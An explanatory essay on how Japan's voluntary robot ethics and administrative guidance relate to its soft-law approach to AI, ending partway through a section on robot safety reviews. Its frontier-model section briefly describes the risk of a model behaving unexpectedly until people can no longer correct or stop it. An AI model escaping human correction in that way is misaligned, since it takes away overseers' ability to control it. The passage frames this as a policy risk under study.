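# How Japan's robot ethics shaped its voluntary approach to AI governance

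## How Japan steers technology without binding rules

Japan has governed artificial intelligence mainly through principles and guidelines that no court or agency can enforce directly. It took a similar course with robots. From 2004 onwards, Japanese ministries, companies and researchers wrote declarations, safety guidelines and standards for "next-generation robots", the government's term for machines that would work outside factories, among people in homes, hospitals and public places. In the second half of the 2010s the government began publishing principles for AI, and in 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act, which relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and sets no penalties. It is an open question how much of the AI policy grew out of the robot work.

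On 27 November 2026, a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks and would add penalties to Japan's AI law, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government plans to submit the bill to the Diet. Until the Diet passes it, officials may investigate AI companies and give them guidance but cannot fine those that ignore it.

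### Soft law, hard law and administrative guidance

Hard law consists of statutes and orders that the state can enforce against people or companies. Soft law consists of principles, guidelines and standards that are not legally binding. Tsugihiro Okada and Fumiya Igarashi, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, write that soft law relies on voluntary compliance, social norms and concern for reputation, and is useful where technology moves faster than legislation.

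They also warn businesses that "soft" law is not always optional. For example, Japan's agriculture ministry has published guidelines on contracts for AI and farm data. Following them is generally voluntary, but when a farmer uses a government subsidy to adopt smart farming equipment, the service contract must comply. Some scholars call this "semi-hard law".

Administrative guidance (*gyosei shido*) is a narrower idea. It means a non-binding request from a ministry or other public body, which companies usually follow. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993), in the Japanese Law Translation version, defines it as "guidance, recommendations, advice, or other acts" by which a public body seeks some action or inaction from specified persons. The definition excludes formal exercises of public authority, such as refusing a licence. Under this definition, a set of principles addressed to all of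 society is soft law but not administrative guidance, while a letter asking four named companies to change a practice is both.

Nakagawa (1998), in *Administrative Guidance*, defines such guidance as a request that creates no legal rights or duties and stays within the "duties and functions" that statute assigns to the body making it. The request need not belong to any specific programme that the Diet has authorised. Much of the tool's appeal is therefore that a ministry with a broad remit can pursue a policy on which the Diet has never legislated. In the oil crisis of 1973, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) gave the big oil companies informal directions on prices and production. In the 1980s it asked carmakers to restrain their exports. The posts ministry asked broadcasters in the 1970s to shorten their programme hours to save energy.

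The 1993 act set limits on the practice. Officials must rely solely on a company's voluntary cooperation and must not treat the company worse for refusing (Article 32). Officials with licensing powers must not force compliance by hinting that they might use those powers when they cannot or do not intend to (Article 34). The Supreme Court took a similar position that year in a case about Musashino, a city near Tokyo that had asked housing developers for money towards schools and parks. In Nakagawa's reading, the judgment depended on whether the officials had sought truly voluntary cooperation.

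In June 2023 Japan's data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission, sent OpenAI a formal warning about transparency and safeguards. The warning was not binding, but in *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI*, Inoue and Kamata (2025) argue that such warnings set a baseline for compliance, and they place the AI Promotion Act in a Japanese tradition of "regulation by guidance".

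### Why companies follow requests they could refuse

The long campaign over mobile phone charges shows how the Japanese government puts pressure on companies. In August 2018 Yoshihide Suga, then chief cabinet secretary and the government's top spokesman, said that the carriers had room to cut their charges by about 40 percent. The government had no power to regulate those charges (The Japan Times, 2018). But by early November NTT Docomo had announced cuts of 20 to 40 percent for the following year, and the other two large carriers, KDDI and SoftBank, were considering cuts too.

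The carriers had reason to consider their future dealings with the state, because they depend on radio spectrum and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) reviews its plan for reallocating frequencies every year (*Appeal for Opinions on Review of Action Plan for Spectrum Reallocation*, 2020). MIC also sends them requests on much smaller matters. In its *Request for Review of Sales Method for Mobile Terminals by Installment* (2020), it asked Docomo, KDDI, SoftBank and Okinawa Cellular, naming each company's president, to reconsider how they sold handsets on credit. When Suga became prime minister in September 2020 and renewed his demand, KDDI's president, Makoto Takahashi, replied that "we are privileged to use public radio waves", but added that the company also had to grow (The Japan Times, 2020).

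The carriers also faced the prospect of new legislation. In May 2019 the Diet passed a bill to increase competition among them (The Japan Times, 2019). Shortly before he took office, Suga suggested that the government consider charging them more for spectrum, according to Bloomberg's *Suga Keeps Pressure on Japan’s Telecoms Ahead of Elections* (2020). The Administrative Procedure Act restrains officials who make requests, but it does not stop a politician from proposing a new statute or a higher fee. In December 2020 the communications minister began joint meetings on phone charges with the minister responsible for the Fair Trade Commission, the competition authority, under the title *Two Ministers’ Meeting for Reducing of Mobile Phone Charges* (2020).

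The government also used reputation to put pressure on companies. Suga used his first press conference as prime minister to criticise the mobile carriers' profit margins of around 20 percent. KDDI and SoftBank at first lowered prices only at their cheaper secondary brands, and KDDI's chief executive said, correctly as a matter of law, that the government had "no authority" to decide what phone plans cost. The communications minister replied publicly that he was "incredibly disappointed", according to the website Unseen Japan. That December, Docomo unveiled a 20-gigabyte plan for 2,980 yen a month, and its two rivals soon followed with similar plans below 3,000 yen, according to a Jiji Press story that Arab News carried as *Suga's drive to cut mobile rates bears fruit* (2021).

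The requests were only part of the reason for the cuts. A fourth carrier, Rakuten, was preparing to enter the market in 2019, and the new competition rules also encouraged lower prices. One industry analyst whom Jiji quoted thought that only Suga could have brought the cuts about, because he was a former communications minister with influence over the agencies concerned. The first round of cuts was also less generous than it sounded, since many discounts came with conditions.

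Still, the episode suggests that guidance works well with large domestic companies that will need the ministry again. The Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies) draws a similar boundary in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, its paper on Japanese AI policy. It says that most Japanese businesses accept such norms, but that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized companies and malicious actors ignore them.

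### The ministries and their panels

Three parts of the government appear throughout the history of Japanese AI policy. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the successor of MITI, handles industrial policy. It wrote the safety guidelines for next-generation robots and, in 2022, guidelines on how companies should put AI principles into practice. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) oversees telecommunications and broadcasting. It published guidelines for AI research and development in 2017 and for the use of AI in 2019. The Cabinet Office coordinates policy across the government. Officials there prepared the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which the government adopted in 2019.

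The Cabinet Office formally stands above the rivalry of the ministries, but it relies on their officials for AI expertise. According to CSIS, only METI and MIC have such expertise within the government, and even theirs is limited, so most of these officials come from those two ministries on short transfers. CSIS blames this structure for the repeated rewriting of the national AI strategy, which appeared in 2017 and again in 2019 and 2022.

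Policy in this field usually starts with an expert panel convened by a ministry or the Cabinet Office. The panel publishes its findings, and officials turn them into a draft. If the draft contains guidance that a public body intends to give to many companies at once, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires that body to publish the draft and accept public comments for at least 30 days. The final guideline does not need a vote in parliament.

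In May 2023, some months after the release of ChatGPT, the Cabinet Office set up an AI Strategy Council, which soon published a provisional summary of the issues. In June the council instructed METI and MIC to merge and update their existing guidelines. The two ministries issued the result, the current *AI Guidelines for Business*, in April 2024 and had published a revised version by March 2025.

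The Cabinet must approve a bill and the Diet must pass it, and its content can change a good deal in the process. In February 2024 a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a law that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. The bill the Cabinet approved a year later contained no such requirements. The Diet passed it on 28 May 2025 as the AI Promotion Act.

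### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, translating a contract or explaining a chemical reaction. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, so a rule that fixes a technical threshold may need regular revision. Companies that build frontier models include OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

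The term usually comes up in connection with severe risks. One such risk is that someone could misuse a capable model to help them break into computer systems, or make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. In November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group set a similar boundary in a draft concerning high-performance AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or CBRNE terrorism, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026).

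The other risk is unexpected behaviour, where a model acts in ways its developers neither intended nor foresaw. In the extreme case, people could no longer correct or stop it. The Japanese government is also considering this risk, if a Kyodo News report carried by the Chinese site IT之家 in *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026) is accurate. Such dangers differ in kind from those of a care robot. A care robot may drop a patient it is lifting, but its maker can test for that in a laboratory. The maker of a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses to test, and the harm may occur in a country where the company has no office.

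### Four signs of influence

The Japanese government steered oil prices and phone charges by request, so it might well have treated AI the same way even if Japan had never built robots. Observers have also attributed the preference for soft law to Japanese culture and to the wish to encourage innovation. The robot rules and the AI rules were both voluntary, but this alone does not show that the robot rules shaped the AI rules. Four more specific signs would show it, and anyone can check for them in published documents.

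- Shared wording. Phrases from the robot documents would turn up again in the AI principles. An obvious candidate is coexistence (*kyosei*), the aim that people and robots, and later AI, should live and work side by side. The check is to compare the texts in order of date. If foreign AI documents of the same years contain the phrase as well, it proves little, since Japanese drafters could have found it there.

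- Shared people. The same researchers, executives or officials would have worked on both subjects. Panels publish their membership, so the names are easy to compare. Some overlap is likely in any case when so few officials know the field and the Cabinet Office borrows its staff. Better evidence would be a person who demonstrably carried a particular proposal from a robot panel to an AI panel.

- Shared institutions. The same ministry, research institute or standards committee would have handled robots first and AI afterwards. METI meets this test at once, as author of the robot safety guidelines and joint author of the AI guidelines for business. But METI is responsible for most of Japanese industry and would probably have taken up AI anyway, so one has to look further down, at the division or committee that did the drafting.

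- Shared methods. AI policy would repeat procedures that officials had worked out for robots, for example asking a manufacturer to assess the risks of its own product, or running trials in a limited area before writing general rules. The procedures are on record in the guidelines themselves. This sign is the easiest to over-read, because ministries were governing by request decades before either technology reached the public. A method counts as a legacy of the robot years only if it was distinctive of them, or if the people who wrote the AI rules cited the robot rules as their model.

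## The idea of living with robots and the dispute about its cultural roots

Many accounts of Japanese robotics start with religion and comic books, which predate government interest in robots. As Gygi notes in *Robot Companions*, writers often describe contemporary Japan "in utopian terms", as a country where people and robots live and work in harmony, and some anthropologists credit an "animist unconscious" that lets people attribute life to man-made things. If they are right, culture could have shaped both the robot guidelines and the AI principles, making them similar even if no official drew on one to write the other.

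### Spirits in tools, buddha-nature in machines

Animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things and man-made objects, runs through Shinto, Japan's native religion. In *‘Rinri’*, Naho Kitano (2006), then at Waseda University in Tokyo, argues that this belief prepared the Japanese for robots. Kitano writes that people first found spirits in the sun, mountains and trees, and later in everyday tools. Before modern times they often marked a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, when it was thought to gain a spirit of its own. Some still take broken tools to a temple or shrine for a ritual burning, or take the car to a shrine at New Year to pray against accidents. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took its humanoid Kiyomori to the Munakata Taisha shrine to pray for safety and for the success of the robot industry.

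Kitano describes a spirit that a machine acquires by serving one owner closely for many years. This spirit is unlike the independent mind of a robot in Western science fiction.

Buddhism is a second source of the idea. The roboticist Masahiro Mori, who proposed in 1970 that almost-human machines strike people as eerie (the "uncanny valley"), also held that there must be "buddha-nature in the machines and robots that my colleagues and I make", just as there is in dogs, insects and bacteria. Buddha-nature is roughly the capacity for enlightenment. Mori thought that someone who recognises it in a machine can live in harmony with the machine. *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics* (Jecker and Nakazawa, 2022) offers this view as a key to understanding Japanese attitudes.

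*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) adds a historical argument. Judaism, Christianity and Islam forbid idols, so a machine in human form can look like an attempt to take over God's role. The neo-Confucian teaching that many samurai followed had no creator God and did not separate mind from matter. Japan's nineteenth-century modernisers could therefore take up Western science without resistance from Shinto or Buddhism.

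The artist Osamu Tezuka introduced Astro Boy, an atomic-powered robot child known in Japan as Mighty Atom, in 1951, six years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Tezuka knew the Western stories of murderous machines. *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot" and ends with the extermination of humanity, had been staged in Tokyo in 1924. Tezuka's robot instead protects people and obeys the three laws of the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, which forbid a robot to harm humans. Despite their cosy reputation, the comics also contain ethical conflicts between humans and robots. Stefan Krebs, whose abstract Capurro reprints in *The Quest for Roboethics* (2011), sorted these conflicts into several categories.

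Kitano's second argument concerns *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics. Scholars struggled to translate the Western term until 1881, when they settled on this older Confucian word. Its first character refers to an orderly group of people and its second to a reasonable way of doing things, so *rinri* roughly means the reasonable way to keep human relationships in harmony. Kitano relies on the philosopher Tetsuro Watsuji, who pointed out that *ningen*, a Japanese word for "human being", contains the character for "between". On this account, people learn what they owe others by knowing their place in a set of relationships, and those who overstep it face condemnation and feel shame. Kitano extends the idea to machines, arguing that an owner who treats a robot properly can expect it to behave respectfully and safely in return.

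### What these ideas would predict

If spirits in tools were the main influence, we would expect officials to write rules about how owners should treat, repair and dispose of robots. If Mori's Buddhism were, the rules would more likely encourage people to examine their own attitude to a machine than keep machines firmly subordinate. Astro Boy would encourage generous spending on robots and an interest in giving them good character. *Rinri* suggests duties that closely resemble soft law. They come with a role, such as maker, seller or owner, and people fulfil them because others expect them to.

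The published rules of the 2000s match these predictions poorly. According to Honda's *From Engineering Ethics to Robot Ethics* (2022), METI's 2007 guidelines for next-generation robots emphasise safety, address manufacturers and leave out consumers' attitudes. The rule that best fits the animist prediction comes from South Korea. In a draft robot ethics charter from the same year, the country's trade ministry asked users to respect robots "as they would a human friend" and not to abuse them. Korea has Buddhist and Confucian traditions, so the charter is compatible with the arguments from Mori and *rinri*, but nobody can trace it to Shinto. Chiba University in Japan also adopted a charter for its robot researchers in 2007, based on Asimov's laws.

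The explanation based on *rinri* (ethics) is better, but it is hard to see what evidence could count against it. The ministries' older habit of administrative guidance explains the use of soft law for robots equally well.

Kitano claims less than many who cite her. She concedes that law on the safe use of robots "will not state the animistic point of view", but argues that people who believe in a robot's spirit will accept it more readily, which makes practical guidelines easier to prepare. Testing this argument requires looking at public attitudes.

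### What the surveys found

The philosopher Makoto Kureha (呉羽, 2021) gives the fullest critique of the animism argument in *日本人とロボット* ("Japanese people and robots"). Kureha distinguishes attributing a soul to an object from feeling friendly towards it, two attitudes that supporters of the argument usually conflate. Someone who hits the television when the picture fails is treating it as a living thing, but not as a friend. Japanese folklore itself includes *tsukumogami*, old tools that have acquired spirits and sometimes put curses on people.

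The evidence on beliefs about souls partly supports the cultural argument. In a 1999 survey of young people in Japan, Britain and Ireland, the Japanese more often said that both living and non-living things have life or a soul. A comparison of Japanese and American students, published in 2020, had a similar result.

Most of the evidence contradicts the idea that the Japanese are unusually friendly towards robots. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published an online survey covering China, Germany, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. It measured negative attitudes towards interacting with robots, their influence on society and emotions during the interaction. The Americans were the most positive about interacting with robots and the Mexicans the most negative. The Japanese were "concerned about the impact robots might have on society", and particularly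 about the emotional side of dealing with them. Bartneck's team suggested that the Japanese knew robots' shortcomings because they had seen more real ones. The team recruited some participants through special-interest groups such as online robot forums, so it is risky to generalise the results to whole countries.

MacDorman and colleagues instead drew random samples of academic staff, which included 479 people at Indiana University in the United States and 237 at Osaka University in Japan. The Japanese had read about, watched and handled robots far more often. Japanese men reported an average of 11.8 such experiences, compared with 7.0 for American men. The Japanese also gave slightly warmer answers, with men placing robots about half a point higher than American men did on an eleven-point scale from cold to warm. Both groups still clearly preferred people to robots.

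The researchers added an implicit association test so that they would not have to rely on what people said about themselves. Participants pressed one of two keys to sort silhouettes of robots and humans, and pleasant and unpleasant words. People tend to answer faster when the same key is used for two things they already associate, so the score is based on the difference in speed. A negative score meant that a person linked pleasant words more closely with humans than with robots. Men averaged −0.40 in both countries. In a second test with pictures of weapons, both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, and the Americans did so more than the Japanese.

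This is good evidence against a large national difference, at least among academics, although 95 percent of the Japanese participants were men. The researchers also warn that such tests measure associations, which may differ from what a person believes. Other studies point in a similar direction. Kureha also reports a 2008 comparison of students in Japan, South Korea and the United States, in which the Japanese had the weakest images of robots, whether good or bad. A 2014 study found Japanese and European students about equally positive about robots, though the Japanese liked humanoid robots more. A later comparison found the same difference between Japanese and British people, but a 2017 study found Americans more comfortable with humanoids than Japanese people were. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues,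 2022) describes "a great deal of confusion in the literature" and notes that almost all earlier studies relied on questionnaires alone.

Jecker and Nakazawa cite a 2020 Pew Research Center report in which 65 percent of Japanese respondents said that AI had been good for society, compared with 47 percent of Americans. Pew's question was about computer systems, not robots. The figure was higher still in Singapore (72 percent), South Korea (69), India (67) and Taiwan (66), so Shinto and Astro Boy cannot explain optimism that is at least as common in countries without them.

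### The making of a robot-loving nation

Many Japanese people believe that they are especially fond of robots, even if they are not. MacDorman and colleagues say that the Japanese see themselves collectively as a robot-friendly culture, and suggest that people unsure of their own feelings may fall back on whatever explanation is popular. Japanese robotics researchers often told the team that Shinto animism explained their country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to being an animist.

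The popular explanation is fairly recent. Kureha traces it to a speech that the anthropologist Tadao Umesao gave at an industrial design congress in Kyoto in 1973. Umesao said that the gods had begun to dwell in machines and buildings, and pointed to the New Year decorations that people put on their cars. The scholar Takuji Okuno seems to have been the first to use the term "techno-animism", in 1983. Kitano takes much of her account of spirits in tools from a 1985 book by the historian Mitsukuni Yoshida, published by the carmaker Mazda.

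Several anthropologists and historians conclude that government, companies and roboticists built up the image because it was useful to them. Gray sets out their main arguments in a Stanford master's thesis, *Living with Robots, Life with Robots* (2026). Jennifer Robertson shows how official and corporate messages shape the public's picture of robots. Selma Šabanović finds that robotics researchers construct stories of Japanese uniqueness to ground their own work, and Mateja Kovacic traces the robots' supposed ancestry through the promotion of Japanese manufacturing. James Wright separately critiques Japan's AI ethics.

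Robertson's best example is Paro, a therapeutic robot seal. The city of Nanto entered Paro in a family register, naming its Japanese developer as the father. Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades cannot have a register of their own unless they naturalise. Robertson concludes that the distinction between Japanese and foreign matters more in Japan than the distinction between human and machine. She also links the enthusiasm for robots to the government's reluctance to admit immigrant workers.

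The claim that the Japanese lived in harmony with nature and then extended this attitude to machines is also doubtful. Kureha cites the historian Conrad Totman, who found that heavy logging twice threatened Japan's forests before industrialisation. The shogunate and the villages saved them the second time with felling limits and replanting, for practical reasons. Practical reasons may also explain why factory robots met little opposition in Japan, as large companies offered lifetime employment and retrained workers whose jobs were taken over by machines.

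Historians call a recent custom that people present as ancient an "invented tradition". Such a tradition can still affect what people do. Gray objects that the critics have mostly tried to deconstruct what roboticists say about culture, even though the roboticists are acting on it. One of Gray's cases is Robot Friendly, a grassroots scheme begun in 2020. Participating cafes, hotels and shops display a blue sticker saying that customers may enter with their robots. Another is the government's Moonshot research programme, which aims for robots that live and learn alongside people by 2050. Gray's interviewees often cited Shinto, Buddhism and friendly cartoon robots to explain such work.

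This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that debunking the tradition disproves its influence. However, the examples show only that belief in coexistence led people to build robots and make room for them, not that it determined how the state should control a machine or whether a rule should carry penalties. If the image of a robot-loving nation did guide officials in those decisions, its influence should be easier to trace than that of an ancient religion, because the image spread through reports and speeches, most of which survive.

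Kureha thinks the robot industry would do better to drop the story of a special Japanese bond with machines, because praising that bond can distract from real problems, such as the gender stereotypes Robertson found in the design of humanoids. Yuko Takahashi, who ran the 2020 comparison of students, accepts that Japanese culture is animistic but denies that animism alone is enough to determine what is right. She also thinks evidence about attitudes is not a sufficient basis for an ethics. Kureha (2023) replied with a defence of evidence-based robot ethics in *〈証拠に基づくロボット倫理〉の擁護*. If Takahashi is right about animism, it could make the public more receptive to robots without giving ministries any guidance on what to require of the makers.

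### The values missing from AI ethics

Jecker and Nakazawa extend the cultural argument from robots to AI. They start from a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which found eleven recurring values in 84 documents on AI ethics from around the world. Five appeared in most of the documents: transparency, justice, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. The other six appeared in a minority: beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity and solidarity. Jobin's team saw a "negativity bias" because the documents focus more on preventing harm than on what AI could do for people.

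Jecker and Nakazawa suspect a Western bias as well. They connect the five common values with Western fears of machines, from *R.U.R.* to *The Terminator*, and the six rarer ones with Japanese optimism. They use the seven Moonshot goals to fill out these neglected values, and recommend international guidelines that combine both sets. Western caution would check Japanese exuberance, while Japanese optimism would be a reminder that some risks are worth taking. They do not claim that all Japanese people, or only Japanese people, hold such views.

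The count is solid, but the national labels come from Jecker and Nakazawa, not from the review. Dignity, freedoms and solidarity are the titles of three chapters in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so it is odd to call them Japanese values that the West neglects. The Moonshot goals are also weak evidence about ethics, since they are targets for research funding and include quantum computers and cows that emit less methane. The underlying complaint, that lists of AI principles cover harm more than benefit, could be true even if East and West did not differ. Comparing Japan's own AI principles with foreign ones from the same years would better test whether Japan's give more room to benefits.

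### Was there a Japanese robot ethics?

People who speak of a Japanese tradition of robot ethics may mean popular culture, academic work or government policy, and the three have separate histories. Popular culture came first, with Astro Boy in 1951.

Academic robot ethics is harder to date. Honda, who teaches at Kanazawa Medical University, argues that Japan started late. Japanese humanoids amazed visitors to the 2005 Aichi Expo, but the country then fell behind in robot development, partly, Honda thinks, because the delay in examining ethical issues held up the rules for using robots. European engineers had started earlier. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio organised the first international symposium on "roboethics" in Sanremo in January 2004, and Honda lists the Fukuoka declaration of that February among the meetings that followed on Veruggio's initiative. Honda wants researchers,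 manufacturers and citizens to draw up a Japanese robot ethics charter together.

It is easier to show that the public debate on robot ethics came late than that the delay did harm. Honda's most vivid example is a Panasonic engineer's explanation of why the company had not brought out a robot vacuum cleaner. "We have the technology", the engineer said, but the company could not guarantee complete safety. The machine might bump into the family's Buddhist altar, knock over a candle and burn the house down, and Panasonic would be liable. A public debate on ethics might have made customers more tolerant of such risks, as Honda hopes. But the engineer was worried about liability, which a voluntary charter would not have removed.

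Japanese philosophers had been writing about robots for decades. *日本におけるロボット倫理学* ("Robot ethics in Japan") (岡本, 2013), by Shinpei Okamoto, begins with Natsuhiko Yoshida's *The Philosophy of Robots* of 1971. Yoshida discussed the *kyosei*, or coexistence, of humans and robots, and worried that living with machines that talk and think like people might make us lose sight of everything transcendent, such as religion and beauty. METI's panel on next-generation robots used a different Japanese word for coexistence, *kyozon*, in the title of its 2004 report. The use of *kyosei* in later AI documents therefore does not alone show that the word came from METI.

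In 1998 the philosopher Masao Kurosaki argued that robots could not bear responsibility in the coming decades, so any ethics must be for the people who make and use them. But most Japanese philosophical writing on robots dealt with whether a robot could have a mind, and little of it reached readers abroad. When the American philosopher Patrick Lin and his co-editors published the collection *Robot Ethics* in 2011, it had no Japanese contributor. Lin said he had wanted one but had not found a suitable paper. The philosopher Kohji Ishihara had begun a research project on robot ethics with Japanese and foreign roboticists only in 2009.

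Scholars still disagree about how much Japan has lacked an ethics of robots. Nakada (2019), in *Robots seen from the perspectives of Japanese culture, philosophy, ethics and aida*, calls it superficial to say that Japan has little ethical discussion of robots, but grants that autonomy and responsibility, the usual Western topics, are not "hot" there. Murakami (2025), in *&lt;Kijin Ba&gt;'s &lt;Rinri&gt; and Social Responsibility*, still finds no ethical code for robots in Japan and thinks this jeopardizes the country's future as a "robot superpower".

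METI published its safety guidelines in 2007, two years before the philosophers in Ishihara's project began their work. Ethics seems to have rarely come up in the government's own projects. Kitano, who took part in a few of them, including work on rescue robots, wrote in 2006 that she hardly ever found an occasion to discuss it there.

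## Rules for robots outside the factory, 2004 to 2016

In February 2004, participants in an international robot fair in Fukuoka, a city in southern Japan, issued the World Robot Declaration. They expected next-generation robots to be partners that coexist with people, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. The rest of the short declaration is about creating a market for robots. The participants wanted special zones for testing robots, standards that would make the public more willing to accept them, purchases by public bodies, and help for small companies entering the business. The declaration has no legal force and does not list anything that robots or their makers must not do.

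METI shared this outlook. In April 2004 its panel on next-generation robots published a vision of a 2025 society in which people and robots coexist. In May the ministry named robots among seven industries that Japan should build up. The safety rules grew out of this industrial policy. In *ロボット政策研究会 報告書* ("Report of the Robot Policy Committee"), METI's Robot Policy Committee (2006) expected safety work to make society more receptive to robots and so enlarge the market.

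### The market METI expected

METI forecast in May 2004 that the domestic robot market would grow from about 0.5 trillion yen to 1.8 trillion in 2010 and 6.2 trillion in 2025. Daily life would account for 3.3 trillion of the 2025 total, manufacturing for 1.4 trillion, medicine and welfare for 0.9 trillion, and public services for 0.55 trillion. The breakdown relied on 2001 estimates by the Japan Robot Association, the industry's trade body.

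This market barely existed yet. The committee put 2004 sales of non-industrial robots at about 7 billion yen, compared with 577 billion yen for industrial robots. To meet the forecast, sales of robots outside manufacturing would have had to grow nearly 700-fold in 21 years, or about 36 percent a year. Much of the excitement came from one product, the robot dog AIBO, which went on sale in 1999. Komatsu (小松, 2003), writing for a government research institute, credited AIBO's popularity with drawing attention and new companies to household robots, then a market of about 5 billion yen a year.

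By 2010 METI had a new forecast with later dates, 2.9 trillion yen in 2020 and 9.7 trillion in 2035. In *ロボットと共存する安全安心な社会システムの構築に向けて* ("Towards a safe and secure social system that coexists with robots"), METI's industrial machinery division (2010) also reported that Paro, a therapeutic seal and one of the early care robots, had sold about 1,700 units since 2005 at 350,000 yen each. Those sales come to roughly 600 million yen in five years.

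In 2016 the world market for robots that care for elderly people or help disabled people was still worth only $19.2 million, although Japanese companies made most of them, according to International Federation of Robotics data quoted in *The Significance of Robot Safety Standards for the Development of Life Support Robots* (Kurihara, 2018). That is about 2 billion yen, compared with the 900 billion that METI had forecast for medicine and welfare in Japan alone. The categories do not match exactly and nine years remained before the forecast date, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in definition.

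The 2023 *ロボットアクションプラン* ("Robot Action Plan") from NEDO, the government's research funding agency, counted more than 30 public-private development projects since 2015 but still found a gap between the robots and what workplaces needed. In May of 2025, the target year, the Japan Robot Association's (日本ロボット工業会) *ロボット産業ビジョン 2050* ("Robot Industry Vision 2050") reported steady progress in manufacturing but described the spread of robots to the rest of society as yet to come, and its subtitle still refers to robots that coexist with people.

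Kurihara blames high prices, limited demand and poor standards. Of the three, METI could do the most about standards, and by 2016 an international safety standard for these machines had been in force for two years. If missing rules had been the main obstacle, sales should have started to rise by then.

### How the safety guidelines worked

The ministry tried out its ideas at the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, where companies showed about 100 service robots, including cleaners, guards, receptionists and an intelligent wheelchair. Manufacturers of the robots closest to market, and of some prototypes, submitted a "safety specification" for review by an expert committee on robot safety. The committee asked whether the design had removed as much danger as possible and whether staff could realistically watch for whatever remained. Manufacturers also had to take out insurance. No robot caused an accident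 during the six months of the fair, and the Robot Policy Committee counted this as a success. But trained staff were watching the robots, and nobody could guarantee such supervision in a private home.

In May 2006 the Robot Policy Committee recommended safety guidelines for next-generation robots. METI officials told The Japan Times that manufacturers would have to fit enough sensors to keep robots from running into people, use soft and light materials in case they did, and install emergency shut-off buttons. The ministry was also considering an independent testing body and an insurance system. A METI roadmap reproduced by the Cabinet Office (内閣府) also included rules on safety, liability and insurance, to prepare for robots that would first clean and guard buildings and later care for people.

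METI had a draft by April 2007 and published the guidelines that year. They apply a method that engineers already used for other machinery:

1. The manufacturer describes who will use the robot, where and for what, including misuse that it can reasonably foresee. It then lists the hazards, such as crushing, falling, electric shock or a collision.
2. It estimates the risk of each hazard. United Press International (2007), in *Japan drafts rules for advanced robots*, reported that the draft defined risk by two things, how likely a danger is and how severe it would be.
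3. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer changes the design, for instance by making the robot lighter, slower or weaker.
4. It adds protective devices against the risk that the design could not remove. These include guards, sensors and stop buttons.
5. It tells users about the remaining risk in warnings, manuals and training.

Because the order matters, a manufacturer may not just print a warning about a sharp edge that it could have rounded off. It must also repeat the assessment after every change, because a protective device can create a new hazard. A 2013 article in the *Panasonic Technical Journal*, *次世代ロボット安全* ("Safety of next-generation robots"), presents this loop as the design principle for all machinery, including robots.

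Under the draft, advanced robots would also keep a log of the injuries they caused, and the government would convene industrialists, academics, officials and lawyers to write stricter measures. METI therefore did not present the guidelines as final.

The method came from international standards such as ISO 12100, on the design of safe machines, and ISO/IEC Guide 51, on how to cover safety in standards. An AI guideline under which companies assess their own risks could have drawn the idea from these standards, or from banking or medicine, rather than from METI's robot policy.

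### A patient lift, with invented numbers

Suppose a company is developing a robot that lifts a patient from bed into a wheelchair. The numbers here are illustrative. The company scores severity from 1 (a bruise) to 4 (death) and likelihood from 1 (almost never) to 5 (weekly), then multiplies the two. It accepts a score of 4 or less. It tolerates a score from 5 to 9 only if reducing the risk further would be impracticable or cost far too much, and it does not sell a robot with a score of 10 or more.

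The worst hazard is dropping the patient. In the first design, the arms lift the patient a metre above a hard floor and go slack if the power fails.

| Stage | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Lower lifting height, arms that lock without power | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Sensor that blocks the lift until both straps are closed | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Weight limit, manual and staff training | 3 | 2 | 6 |

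The new design helps most because it makes a fall both less likely and less harmful. The strap sensor only makes a fall less likely. The company does not count the manual as reducing the risk, since a tired nurse on a night shift may not follow it, but the company must still tell the nursing home that some risk of a fall remains.

The company then adds an emergency stop button and repeats the assessment. Pressing the button halfway through a lift leaves a frightened patient hanging in the air, which the team rates at severity 2 and likelihood 4, for a score of 8. The company fits a hand crank so that a nurse can lower the patient, and the score falls to 4. Stopping may not be the safe response for a care robot, as it nearly always is for a factory machine.

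Such scores only rank hazards, so a score of 16 does not mean four times as much danger as a score of 4. Two honest teams could score the same lift differently, and the result also depends on the list of hazards each team started with.

### Seven robots under test

*Consideration on safety for emerging technology* (Kabe, Tanaka and colleagues, 2009) describes how reviewers applied this kind of assessment to real products. The reviewers belonged to the Safety Engineering Laboratory, a non-profit that safety professionals founded in Tokyo in 2002. They thought ordinary certification was too heavy a burden for such a young industry, so they devised a lighter procedure. A manufacturer submitted its risk assessment, drawings, test records and manual. A small group of specialists checked these and watched the robot run, and a committee of ten made the final decision.

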